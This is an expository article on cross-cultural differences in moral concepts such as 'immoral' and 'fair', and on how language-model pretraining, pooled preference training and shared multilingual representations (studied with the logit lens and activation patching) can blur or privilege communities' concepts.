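| Having casual sex with many people | 17 | 76 | 64 |
| Being disrespectful to parents | 30 | 59 | 74 |
| Littering | 20 | 35 | 67 |
| Swearing loudly in public | 16 | 35 | 75 |
| Spitting in the street | 11 | 42 | 70 |

The other 58% of the Beijing students called murder wrong but did not think *bu daode* was the best word for it. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students may see killing as a matter for the law. In the Confucian tradition, people develop good character through courteous behaviour in everyday life, so an act can be too extreme to count as a lapse in manners or character.

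A third study asked 128 Americans and 315 people in mainland China to rate how harmful and how uncivilised a set of acts were. Among Americans, the percentage who called an act immoral correlated at 0.92 with its harmfulness and at 0.75 with its incivility. Among Chinese participants, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.83. The two groups largely agreed about which acts were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80, so they differed mainly in what they meant by "immoral". But their ratings of incivility correlated at only 0.14, so "uncivilised" may not translate well either, which makes it a weak explanation of what *bu daode*, the Chinese term for "immoral", means.

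The students in Hong Kong answered in Chinese, but the acts they listed in the first study correlated more strongly with those listed in Melbourne (0.58) than with those listed in Shanghai (0.15). Buchtel and colleagues attribute this to Hong Kong's mixed Chinese and Western heritage, including its moral education. The same word can evidently express somewhat different concepts in two communities that share a written language.

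Another Chinese word might match "immoral" better. In *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) asked 349 people in the United States, China and Lithuania to list either immoral or uncultured acts. The two Chinese lists shared seven of their top ten acts, and both had being loud, littering and spitting as the top three. The two American lists shared only stealing, and the two Lithuanian lists shared three acts.

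The team then tried two more Chinese terms. For *bu lunli*, roughly "unethical", participants listed insults, fighting, adultery and neglect of one's duties to parents. *Bu hefa*, "illegal", came closest to the American idea of immorality, with killing, stealing, cheating and rape in the top ten of both lists. Dranseika and colleagues suggest that the English word covers concerns about public behaviour, personal relationships and law that Chinese speakers separate more clearly. Lists of typical examples can't show where a category ends, but together with the labelling study they make it unlikely that a simple translation error explains the difference.

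### Autonomy, community and divinity

The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues proposed a broader scheme, in which people draw on three kinds of ethics. *Separate and unequal* (2026) summarises these as autonomy, which concerns harm and fairness; community, which concerns duties to one's group; and divinity, which concerns purity. The three can condemn the same act for different reasons. If a son neglects his elderly mother, someone thinking in terms of autonomy would object that she suffers, and someone thinking in terms of community would object that he has failed in his role as a son. Someone thinking in terms of divinity might say that he has defiled a sacred bond between parent and child.

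The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues argue that all moral judgments rest on perceived harm. The Chinese ratings in Buchtel and colleagues' third study are evidence against this. Participants could have counted spitting as harmful to society, but how harmful they found an act poorly predicted whether they called it *bu daode*. Shweder's scheme handles some of the Chinese answers better, since disrespect for parents clearly belongs under community. Spitting is harder to place because it could violate either public order or purity.

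### "Right", "wrong" and "fair"

Shweder's summary uses the word "fairness", and the linguist Anna Wierzbicka objects to treating such words as neutral terms for everyone's morality. In *The Story of Right and Wrong*, a chapter of her book *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006), she accepts that all languages have words for "good", "bad" and "true", but argues that "right" and "wrong" have no equivalents even in other European languages. For example, English reference books define conscience as a sense of right and wrong, whereas Thomas Aquinas wrote of *bonum* and *malum*, good and bad.

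Comparing concepts requires a vocabulary that does not belong to one culture, as she argues in *On folk conceptions of mind* (2006). She and Cliff Goddard, another linguist, therefore define words using only a small set of simple meanings that they believe every language can express, such as "people", "do", "want" and "bad". Wierzbicka's definition of "that's not fair", said of a person X, runs roughly as follows:

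1. X did something bad, and people can know this.
2. Others will agree, because they all think about some things in the same way.
3. They think that when people want to do things with others, some kinds of action are allowed and some are not, because those would be bad for the others.
4. They expect nobody to do the forbidden things.
5. X did one of them.
6. Other people can therefore tell X, "you can't do things like this".

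The definition does not mention equal shares. Wierzbicka points out that even the father of an only child can be "strict but fair". If the rule is no television before homework, he is fair when he allows television afterwards. The definition also separates "fair" from "just". She argues that a traditional king could be just but not fair, because he rules over his subjects rather than doing things with them under common rules.

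Translators can easily miss such differences. When the psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children what was not *juste*, they mentioned lying, stealing, breaking things, cheating at games and unequal pieces of cake. His English translator wrote "not fair", although English speakers would hardly call breaking a plate unfair.

The linguist Mark Liberman had seen no convincing evidence that people's language affects how they play the ultimatum game, which he discussed in his 2009 Language Log post *No word for fair?*. In the game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing, yet players in many countries turn down low offers. The economist Bart Wilson, who drew on Wierzbicka's work, replied that average offers range from 26% to 48% across cultures, but he also reported a range of 28% to 44% within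 the United States when experimenters changed the set-up.

Refusing a low offer shows that someone objects to the split, but not that they have all six parts of Wierzbicka's concept in mind. In a more direct challenge to her, a native speaker of Slovenian replied to the same post that *pošten* corresponds almost exactly to "fair", and that a different word, *pravičen*, corresponds to "just". Wierzbicka could answer that a closer analysis would reveal a difference. But by a strict enough standard, hardly any word would have an exact equivalent, and the uniqueness of "fair" would mean little. Her definition is more useful as an account of what English speakers take for granted than as proof that nobody else has the idea.

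### Rules and values found in many societies

There is good evidence that people around the world approve of many of the same things. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) propose that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They used game theory to predict that people everywhere would consider seven kinds of behaviour good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to others, dividing disputed goods and respecting others' possessions. They tested this prediction on anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies. According to *Trust and Cooperation*, the accounts almost always mentioned these behaviours and uniformly described them as good.

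This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that moral systems have little in common. It is less of a problem for Wierzbicka, who also believes in some universal moral norms. The study tested whether people approve of dividing disputed goods, which Curry and colleagues classify as fairness, and people can approve of that without thinking of agreed rules that bind everyone. The list also doesn't cover everything that people moralise. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a 2021 review, objects that the theory neglects disgust and purity, which are central to Shweder's ethics of divinity.

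The psychologist Shalom Schwartz studied values more broadly, and Curry and colleagues' supplement summarises a study that matches his work. Students and teachers in 20 countries rated 56 values, in 40 samples of about 200 people each. The researchers mapped the values, placing those with more similar ratings closer together, and checked whether the same groups of values appeared in each sample. Conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) came close to being universal, but their importance varied. Tradition, conformity and benevolence mattered more in communal societies, while self-direction, stimulation and universalism mattered more in societies organised around contracts between individuals.

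### Ranking values and lacking a concept

Schwartz's results illustrate one kind of disagreement, in which people share values but prioritize them differently. For example, two people may both understand and value tradition and self-direction but choose differently when a daughter wants to leave the family business, even though each can describe what the other would be giving up.

People can also disagree because they have no common concept to rank. Wierzbicka cites a story about Ann, an Australian Aboriginal woman, and her friend Janet, an Anglo Australian whose husband keeps the local shop. Ann's daughter has been ill, and Ann asks Janet to open the shop on a Saturday afternoon so she can buy food. Janet refuses because everyone has to shop in the morning, but gives Ann some of her own bread. Ann considers Janet a "sister" and feels that she has not been a good one. In Wierzbicka's view,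 Ann's culture has no concept of fairness, and Janet's has no concept of obligations based on kinship.

That seems too strong, since the survey of 60 societies suggests that people almost everywhere approve of helping relatives. Janet may have put the rule above her friend. But "sister" probably means something different to each of them. If Janet does not count an unrelated friend as a sister, she could believe strongly in helping sisters and still see no family duty to weigh against the shop's opening hours.

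Disagreement about values and disagreement about what a moral word means can look the same in a questionnaire. A student in Vancouver and one in Beijing might give opposite answers when asked whether killing or spitting is more "immoral", while agreeing that killing does far more harm. A researcher who took the answers as a ranking of the same values would wrongly conclude that the Beijing student cares less about human life.

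## How training turns many communities' text into a mixture, an average or a majority view

A model's training data can include text by people in Vancouver and people in Beijing, usually without any label explaining what each author means by "immoral". The model is trained to predict all of it. Communities that write more of the text have more influence on those predictions, so it helps to know how training data divides between languages.

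### Languages in the training data

Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, sampled 100,000 documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found that 43.0% were in English and 9.8% were in Russian, the second most common language. Training sets often contain a much larger share of English. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) was trained on two trillion tokens, and 89.7% of its corpus was English. Only 0.13% was Chinese, although Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues point out in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) that this still comes to 2.6 billion tokens.

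Some newer open models cover more languages, and their developers publish details of the training data. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose developers repeated Spanish and Catalan text to give those languages more weight. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss model trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) gives the language shares for EuroLLM-1.7B, a European model whose developers changed the mix for the last tenth of training. *MrBERT* (2026) lists token counts for an encoder, a model that represents text but does not write it.

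| Training set | English | Some other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (sample) | 43.0% | Russian 9.8%, Japanese 4.2%, Chinese 4.1% |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 89.7% | German 0.17%, Chinese 0.13% |
| EuroLLM-1.7B (2024) | 50%, later 32.5% | Spanish and French about 6%, Finnish and Estonian about 1% |
| Salamandra (2025) | 41.7% | Spanish 16.6%, Catalan 1.7% |
| Apertus (2025) | about 56% | all others together about 40%, later about 33% |
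| MrBERT (2026) | 67% | Spanish 8.6%, German 2.9%, Catalan 0.4% |

The Common Crawl figures count documents and the Salamandra figures count words, so small differences between rows mean little. English kept roughly the same share of the Apertus training data throughout, while code and mathematics replaced some of the text in other languages towards the end. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained these models on another two to four trillion tokens, including images and audio, and again published the datasets.

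Most developers are less open. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, lists language composition as a separate item. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects but did not disclose each language's share. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) contrasts Qwen 3 with BLOOM, an older open model whose training data was about 70% non-English.

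Takase and Honda estimated some of the missing figures by having each model write 100,000 passages with no prompt and identifying the language of each passage. English made up 92.3% of the passages from Llama 3.1, 74.9% from Gemma 3 and 73.4% from Qwen 3. Chinese made up 22.8% of Qwen 3's passages, leaving less than 4% for all other languages combined. For Llama 2, whose real shares are public, the method ranked the languages well, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model. This result supports the estimated order of the languages more than the exact percentages.

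A language's share of the training text is also only a rough guide to a community's share. English text includes work by Nigerian and Indian writers, and by people who learned English as a second language and may write with the "semantic accents" that Lewis and colleagues describe.

### Machine-translated text

Some of the text in other languages was translated from English. Many languages have too little text online to train a large model, so developers make more by machine translation. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated a sample of 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. Their collection was larger than HPLT 3.0, a large collection of existing web text, for 19 of the 24 languages they compared. It had 153 times as much Irish and 182 times as much Maltese.

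Idahl and colleagues warn that the names, places and idioms in text translated from English still come from the English originals. Translation systems also have to add details that the English leaves out, such as whether an uncle is the mother's brother or the father's, and may get them wrong. A model trained on these translations learns a pattern of use that no community of speakers produced.

Standard tests can miss this loss. Idahl and colleagues trained small models on 100 billion tokens of either native text or text translated from English, then tested them in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. The models trained on translations scored about 15% higher. The English source had passed a strict quality filter, which may explain part of the gain, and many of the tests were also translated from English. Models trained on native text did better on Norwegian tests of idioms and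 local knowledge. A developer who looked only at the standard scores would therefore choose the text that contains less of the community's own knowledge.

English can also affect which native text a model learns from. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a 35-language model whose developers used an automatic filter to grade web pages by educational quality. They took English pages that another program had graded, translated them into other languages, and trained the filter on the result. The filter's grades for Estonian pages therefore depend partly on how the English pages were graded.

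### The best prediction is a mixture

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average loss over all the text is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in that text. If writers follow a context $c$ with the word $x$ a quarter of the time, the best probability to assign to $x$ is 25%.

These frequencies combine the habits of everyone who might have written $c$. If $k$ stands for a community, the best prediction is

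$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_k P(k\mid c)\,p_k(x\mid c)$$

where $P(k\mid c)$ is the probability that someone from community $k$ wrote the text, given what it contains so far, and $p_k(x\mid c)$ is how often members of that community continue it with $x$.

Suppose that 90% of the text comes from a group whose members call a certain act "immoral" 20% of the time, and 10% comes from a group whose members do so 70% of the time. These rates are invented, but they are not far from those that Buchtel and colleagues found for loud swearing among Western and Beijing students. If nothing in the context indicates who is writing, the best prediction is

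$$0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.7=0.25$$

which fits neither group. Now add a cue, such as a place name or a local turn of phrase, that makes it 95% likely that the writer belongs to the smaller group. The prediction becomes

$$0.05\times0.2+0.95\times0.7=0.675$$

which is close to the smaller group's own rate. The ideal predictor therefore holds a mixture of both groups' concepts, and an average appears only when cues are weak.

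The cue has to be strong because the smaller group starts at 10%. To raise that to 95%, the cue must be 171 times as common in that group's text as in the larger group's. A cue that is nine times as common only makes the two groups equally likely, which gives a prediction of 45%.

Cues can also build up over a passage. If the writer has already called one such act immoral, the probability that they belong to the smaller group rises from 10% to 28%, and the prediction for a second, similar act rises to 34%. A long document may make the writer's community fairly clear, but a short question to a chatbot usually contains far fewer cues.

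Even if a model has learned the mixture perfectly, a chatbot that uses its predictions can still apply the majority's concept to everyone. When there is no cue, a chatbot that samples words in proportion to their probabilities will call the act immoral in a quarter of its answers. One that always picks the more probable answer will never call it immoral, so members of the smaller group, who usually do, will get the larger group's usual answer every time.

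Machine translation makes the language of a text a weaker cue to the concepts its writer uses. If a developer trained a model on all the Maltese text in MultiSynt/MT and HPLT 3.0, less than 1% of that text would come from HPLT 3.0, the native collection. The fact that a text is in Maltese would then be poor evidence that its writer uses Maltese speakers' concepts, although the model might still learn to recognise the style of translated text.

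### Limited capacity and shared parameters

The mixture formula describes a perfect predictor. A real model has a fixed number of parameters, and training adjusts the same parameters for text from every community. Each distinction the model learns uses some of its limited capacity, so training will favour distinctions that reduce the loss by a useful amount.

Learning to separate a small community from a larger one lowers a model's average loss very little. In the example above, suppose that cues always identify the writer's group. Predicting each group's answers separately, instead of predicting 25% for both, would then lower the average loss by about 0.05 each time the question comes up (using natural logarithms). If the smaller group wrote 0.1% of the text instead of 10%, the reduction would be about 0.0006, nearly 90 times smaller. Because a separate concept would lower the loss so little,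 a model of limited size may process the smaller group's word much as it does the larger group's.

Languages still compete when more are added. In the training mixtures of *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), even English falls from 19.4% of the text with 12 languages to 5.7% with 200.

Sharing parameters across languages also has advantages, because what a model learns in one language can help it in another. Takase and Honda compared models of different sizes, some of which had received extra training in Japanese. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge questions in Japanese rose with the total computation used in training, whatever the language, while scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the computation spent on Japanese text. Each trend explained only about 60% of the variation between models, but together they suggest that English text is a much better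 substitute for Japanese text in mathematics than in cultural knowledge.

### Preference training on pooled ratings

Developers often pool the ratings for preference training without recording who preferred what. They then fit a reward model, the second model that scores answers, usually on the assumption that the chance of a rater choosing answer $A$ over answer $B$ depends only on the two scores:

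$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

Imagine that 80% of raters prefer $A$ nine times in ten, and the other 20% prefer it only one time in ten. If everyone rates equally often, $A$ wins $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$ of the comparisons. The gap in scores that reproduces this rate is

$$r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{0.74}{0.26}\approx1.05$$

While training the language model towards high scores, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour, so that it does not change too much. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the earlier probability of answer $y$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best new probabilities are proportional to

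$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds favouring $A$ become $(0.74/0.26)^{10}$, or about 35,000 to 1. These odds apply to every user, including people like the 20% of raters who nearly always prefer $B$. If the developers had fitted a separate reward to that group, the same procedure would have favoured $B$ by more than three billion to 1.

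Such extreme odds come from combining pooling with a small penalty, which turns a preference that most raters share into a near-certainty. With $\beta$ equal to 1, the model would give answer $A$ 74% of the time, just as often as raters chose it. Training that stops early would shift the odds less, but in the same direction.

Pretraining and preference training thus treat the smaller group differently. A cue in the context can bring out that group's concepts in a pretrained model, but it can affect the reward only if it appears in the rated prompts or answers and the raters' preferences varied with it. A rater's nationality can't serve as such a cue if nobody records it.

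### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a rating but the reward model never receives, such as who the rater is or which instructions they were following. They proved that when hidden context is present, the standard method ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred when raters compare it with the other answers.

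Their main example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that mentioning the grant takes 1 point of benefit from each high-income user and gives each low-income user 10 points. If 80% of users have high incomes, the average benefit is $0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times10=1.2$ points. But if people choose the answer that suits them, the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of the comparisons, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers and not how much it matters to them.

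Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. For example, if the low-income students gained only 2 points each, the average benefit would be negative, but every comparison would come out the same. The standard method ranks answers correctly in some conditions, chiefly when the differences between raters behave like random noise that is equally large for every answer. Differences between communities are unlikely to be like that, since people may agree about recipes and disagree about what children owe their parents.

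Giving little weight to strong preferences also has a benefit, because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to whichever group has the most extreme views could be dangerous. The Borda count does not always select the majority's favourite. Suppose raters compare three replies to "Who should I invite to a family dinner?" One lists parents and children, another lists the whole clan, and the third asks which relatives the user has in mind. 60% of raters rank the short list first, the question second and the clan third, while 40% rank the question first, the clan second and the short list last. The question wins 70% of its comparisons and the short list wins 60%, so pooled ratings would favour asking, even though most raters like the short list best. If the question were not an option, the short list would win.

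As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. They tested the models on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When the two kinds of rating were separate, the content of the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When the ratings were mixed without labels, content explained 53%, so the method detected that information was missing. Applied to ratings from several communities, the method could flag answers that divided people, but it would not show which community preferred which answer.

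### Changes in models after tuning

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine versions of two small models, Llama 2 and Mistral, before and after different stages of tuning. Both models are now several generations old. One test used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion. The chat version's answers were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The model's lean towards American over Jordanian opinion grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and over Chinese opinion from 1.4 to 3.1. The comparisons with Brazil, Germany and Australia showed no significant change.

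These shifts are in the direction we would expect from pooling ratings if most raters had American or similar views, but they are far smaller than 35,000 to 1. Ryan and colleagues also could not separate the effect of preference training from that of supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers, because Meta had not released the intermediate version of Llama 2. In three of the four chat models they studied, the preference ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people.

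A test on English dialects separated the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training in the Mistral models. The models were given transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and asked for the secret word. Before tuning, they did about equally badly on all three dialects. In one Mistral version, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Preference training changed accuracy much less. Accuracy improved for every dialect, but the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1.

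Tuning can also help speakers of other languages. Tülu, a dataset its developers meant to be English, turned out to be 13.1% non-English. Fine-tuning on it improved reading comprehension in all nine languages that Ryan and colleagues tested.

A biased reward model does not always pass its bias on to the language model tuned with it. Ryan and colleagues asked a reward model called Starling to score answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries correlated at 0.93 with a 2017 poll of Americans. But the language model tuned with Starling ranked countries much as the untuned Mistral did. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the rewards had little effect on topics missing from the training prompts. Preference training may therefore leave a community's concepts intact on subjects that raters never judged, and put them more at risk on the everyday questions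 that raters judge most often.

The developers of Apertus tried to avoid anonymous pooling on contested questions. They used another model to pick out prompts whose answers depend on ideology, then had a model score the answers against the published Swiss AI Charter. An ordinary reward model scored answers to the other prompts. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues applied a separate charter-training stage only to the smaller of the two models. Users can read the charter and object to it, which they cannot do with a pooled reward. But the charter comes from one country and applies to users everywhere.

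## How trained models map many languages into a shared concept space

Experiments on trained models mostly support an account in which text passes through three stages. The first layers assemble tokens into words and phrases of the input language. In the middle layers, passages with the same meaning get similar hidden states whatever language they are in, and this region is the shared concept space. The last layers turn the result into tokens of the output language. Using the same parameters for every language does not guarantee a shared space, because a model could still keep a separate concept of a flower for each language.

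If that space contains mainly English concepts, a word like *abusua* could lose its Akan meaning there, even when the model answers in Akan.

### The logit lens

The thousands of numbers in a hidden state have no obvious meaning. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, translates them into words. After the last layer, a model compares the hidden state with an output vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary, and the closer the match, the more probable the token. Hidden states have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can apply this final step early:

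$$P_\ell(t)=\frac{e^{u_t\cdot h_\ell}}{\sum_{t'}e^{u_{t'}\cdot h_\ell}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, rescaled the way the model rescales its final hidden state, and $P_\ell(t)$ is the probability the model would assign to $t$ if layer $\ell$ were the last.

Wendler and colleagues used the method on Llama 2. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, such as *neige* and 雪 (snow), followed by *fleur* and a space for its translation. At the last layer, the most probable token is 花, the correct Chinese word. In the middle layers it is "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

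To measure how common this is, they needed prompts with one obvious next word in one identifiable language. They started with 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. They translated these words into German, French and Russian and dropped any translation that began with the same token as the English word, which left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. The model had to translate a word, repeat it, or supply it as the missing word in a sentence, such as one about something people give as a gift and find in gardens.

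When the largest version of Llama 2 translated into Chinese, its 80 layers fell into three groups. Up to layer 40, the logit lens gave almost equal probability to all 32,000 vocabulary tokens. From layer 41 to layer 70, a few tokens had most of the probability, and the English word was more probable than the Chinese one. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word was more probable. The two smaller versions showed the same sequence in both translation and fill-in-the-blank tasks.

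The repetition task was a partial exception. Chinese rose alongside English, while in the other languages English still came first. This may be because English appears less strongly when the model has a single token for the word. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones.

Wendler and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 represents concepts and not English words in its middle layers, but that its concepts lie closer to the English words for them because so much of its training text was in English. If the model instead translated *fleur* into "flower" and then into Chinese, the hidden state in its middle layers should line up with the output vectors about as well as a real token does. On a scale where a typical token scores 100%, the middle layers scored about 20%, and the score rose to 30% in the last layers, as Chinese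 replaced English. Most of the hidden state in the middle layers therefore contains something other than the next word, such as context and the language to write in.

### English routing in whole sentences

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied full sentences, which are closer to normal use than single-word prompts. They had each of four models write 720 sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For every word, they used the logit lens to check whether its English equivalent appeared in earlier layers, a pattern known as English routing. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for water, lake and sun appeared first in English, but *du* and *le* did not.

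In Mandarin, 71% of words passed through English in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23. The share falls as the number of training languages Schut and colleagues list for each model rises, from one for Gemma 2 to 23 for Aya 23. Training on more languages can't be the whole explanation, because Mixtral also routed more French and German words through English than Llama 3.1 did, and both models had plenty of training text in those languages.

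The models routed nouns and verbs through English most often. Aya 23 and Llama 3.1 rarely did so for prepositions, articles and conjunctions. This fits the three-stage account, since a noun expresses a concept, while the choice between *le* and *la* depends on French grammar. Some of the routing in European languages is only apparent, because words like "water" are spelled the same in Dutch and English, a problem that does not arise in Mandarin.

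Schut and colleagues also changed the hidden states to see what happened. A steering vector is a difference between two hidden states, for instance

$$v=h(\text{love})-h(\text{hate})$$

Adding a multiple of the vector $v$ as the model writes steers the text towards the topic of love. Schut and colleagues made such vectors for various topics from sentences in each language, and counted an attempt as successful if the model used the topic word in a coherent sentence. English vectors generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They argue that if the space were universal, every language's vectors should work about equally well.

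That argument is weaker than it looks because the models are trained on far more English than Dutch, so a vector computed from English sentences may simply isolate the topic more cleanly. The vectors for one topic were also fairly similar across languages, especially in the early middle layers, although each included a part specific to its language. In a separate test, the researchers blended the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch. The blends produced correct answers about as often as the originals and mainly changed the answer's language. So the models seem to store a fact largely separately from the language that expresses it, with a tendency to answer in English.

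### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

The logit lens only describes a hidden state, and a pattern it reveals may have no effect on the output. Activation patching tests for effects by copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied it to concepts in Llama 2 as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt that asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and save the hidden state of the last token after one layer.
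2. Run it on a second prompt, which asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". At the same layer and position, replace the hidden state with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and record which word comes out.
4. Repeat for every layer.

The smallest model still produced the Chinese word for "lemon" when the last token's hidden state was replaced in layers 0 to 11. Replacing it in layers 12 to about 16 made the model produce *limone*, the Italian for "lemon", and replacing it in later layers made the model produce *libro*, the Italian for "book". The output language therefore reaches the last token's hidden state before the concept does, and for a few layers a researcher can change the language without changing the concept.

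This result is compatible with two explanations. The model might represent the concept separately from the language, or it might have a German concept of a book and a specific procedure for turning German concepts into Italian words. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues took the hidden state from the word to be translated instead of from the end of the prompt. They collected it from five prompts about the same concept, with the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and averaged the five. If each state is a shared concept $c$ plus a language part $l_i$, then

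$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(c+l_i)=c+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}l_i$$

and the concept survives the averaging. If the concepts were different in each language, the average should be a muddle that the model cannot use.

They put the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt in place of the state for "lemon". The model produced the Chinese word for "book", with a higher probability than when the state came from a single language. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not raise the probability. Averaging across languages also helped several other models, including the Chinese model Qwen 1.5. Llama 2 could also write a definition from an averaged state, and these definitions were at least as good as those it wrote when given the word.

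This is the best evidence that a model can use one concept for many languages, but it comes from concepts such as book and lemon, on which speakers of different languages largely agree. If you average five communities' concepts of a lemon, you lose almost nothing. Averaging English "uncle" with the three Northern Sami words for different uncles would lose more, and a model could still translate the result as "uncle" with confidence. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple concepts. They did not test any specific to one language, such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

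Patching also shows that the middle layers do not contain an English sentence. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) studied phrases such as "the red apple", in which the adjective comes before the noun in German but after it in French (*la pomme rouge*). When Llama 3 translated from German into French, the logit lens showed "apple" where an English sentence would have "red". In the other direction, "red" came first. The words were English but already in the target language's order. In Llama 3, patching began to change the word order at layer 14, the language at layer 17 and the concept at layer 19. The same sequence appeared in eight of nine combinations of model and phrase type.

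The order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual questions in which the answer's content and language entered in the opposite order.

### Shared features in Claude

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model now several generations old. The researchers broke down the model's activity into features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as smallness or French quotation marks. They traced how these features affect one another when the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

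The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in English, French and Chinese, and they triggered a feature for largeness. Other features tracked the language and helped select "large", *grand* or 大. To test this, the researchers replaced the oppositeness features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. These interventions were forceful, since the synonym features had to be set to about six times their normal strength.

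To test how general the pattern is, the researchers ran paragraphs and their translations through the model. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and high in the middle, as the three-stage account predicts. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. But the sharing is incomplete. Of 27 features in the shared parts of the "small" circuits, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified circuits.

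English still had an advantage. The shared features for largeness often directly promoted the English words "large" and "big", while French and Chinese words depended more on additional features for their language. The researchers describe the result as a multilingual representation with English as the default output. Wendler and colleagues hold a similar view, based on different methods and models. On this view, much of the advantage of English arises when the model turns a concept into a word, so it need not affect the concept itself. The evidence is limited, though, because the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even for short prompts, and "small" has an easy equivalent in all three languages.

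### How much of a word's position is shared

Dumas and colleagues assumed that a hidden state could be a concept plus a language. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, measured how well that assumption holds for 101 basic concepts, such as water and night, in 135 languages. The model was a small version of NLLB-200, which Meta built to translate between 200 languages. Mathewson split the vector $e_{c,k}$ for concept $c$ in language $k$ into four parts:

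$$e_{c,k}=\bar{e}+\mu_c+\lambda_k+\varepsilon_{c,k}$$

The vector for concept $c$ in language $k$ is the sum of four parts. The first, $\bar{e}$, is the average of all the vectors. The second, $\mu_c$, is the same for that concept in every language, and the third, $\lambda_k$, is the same for every concept in that language. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{c,k}$, is specific to that concept in that language.

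| Source of variation | Words alone | Words in an English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Language | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Remainder | 29.6% | 31.8% |

The concept explains more of the variation than the language does in both cases. Placing the word in an English sentence removes most of the difference between languages but hardly changes the roughly 30% that neither concept nor language explains. If a language's concept of a river or a relative differs from that of other languages, the difference should appear in this remainder. Errors in the word lists and the model's poor handling of rare words should appear there too, so the figure does not measure how much concepts differ.

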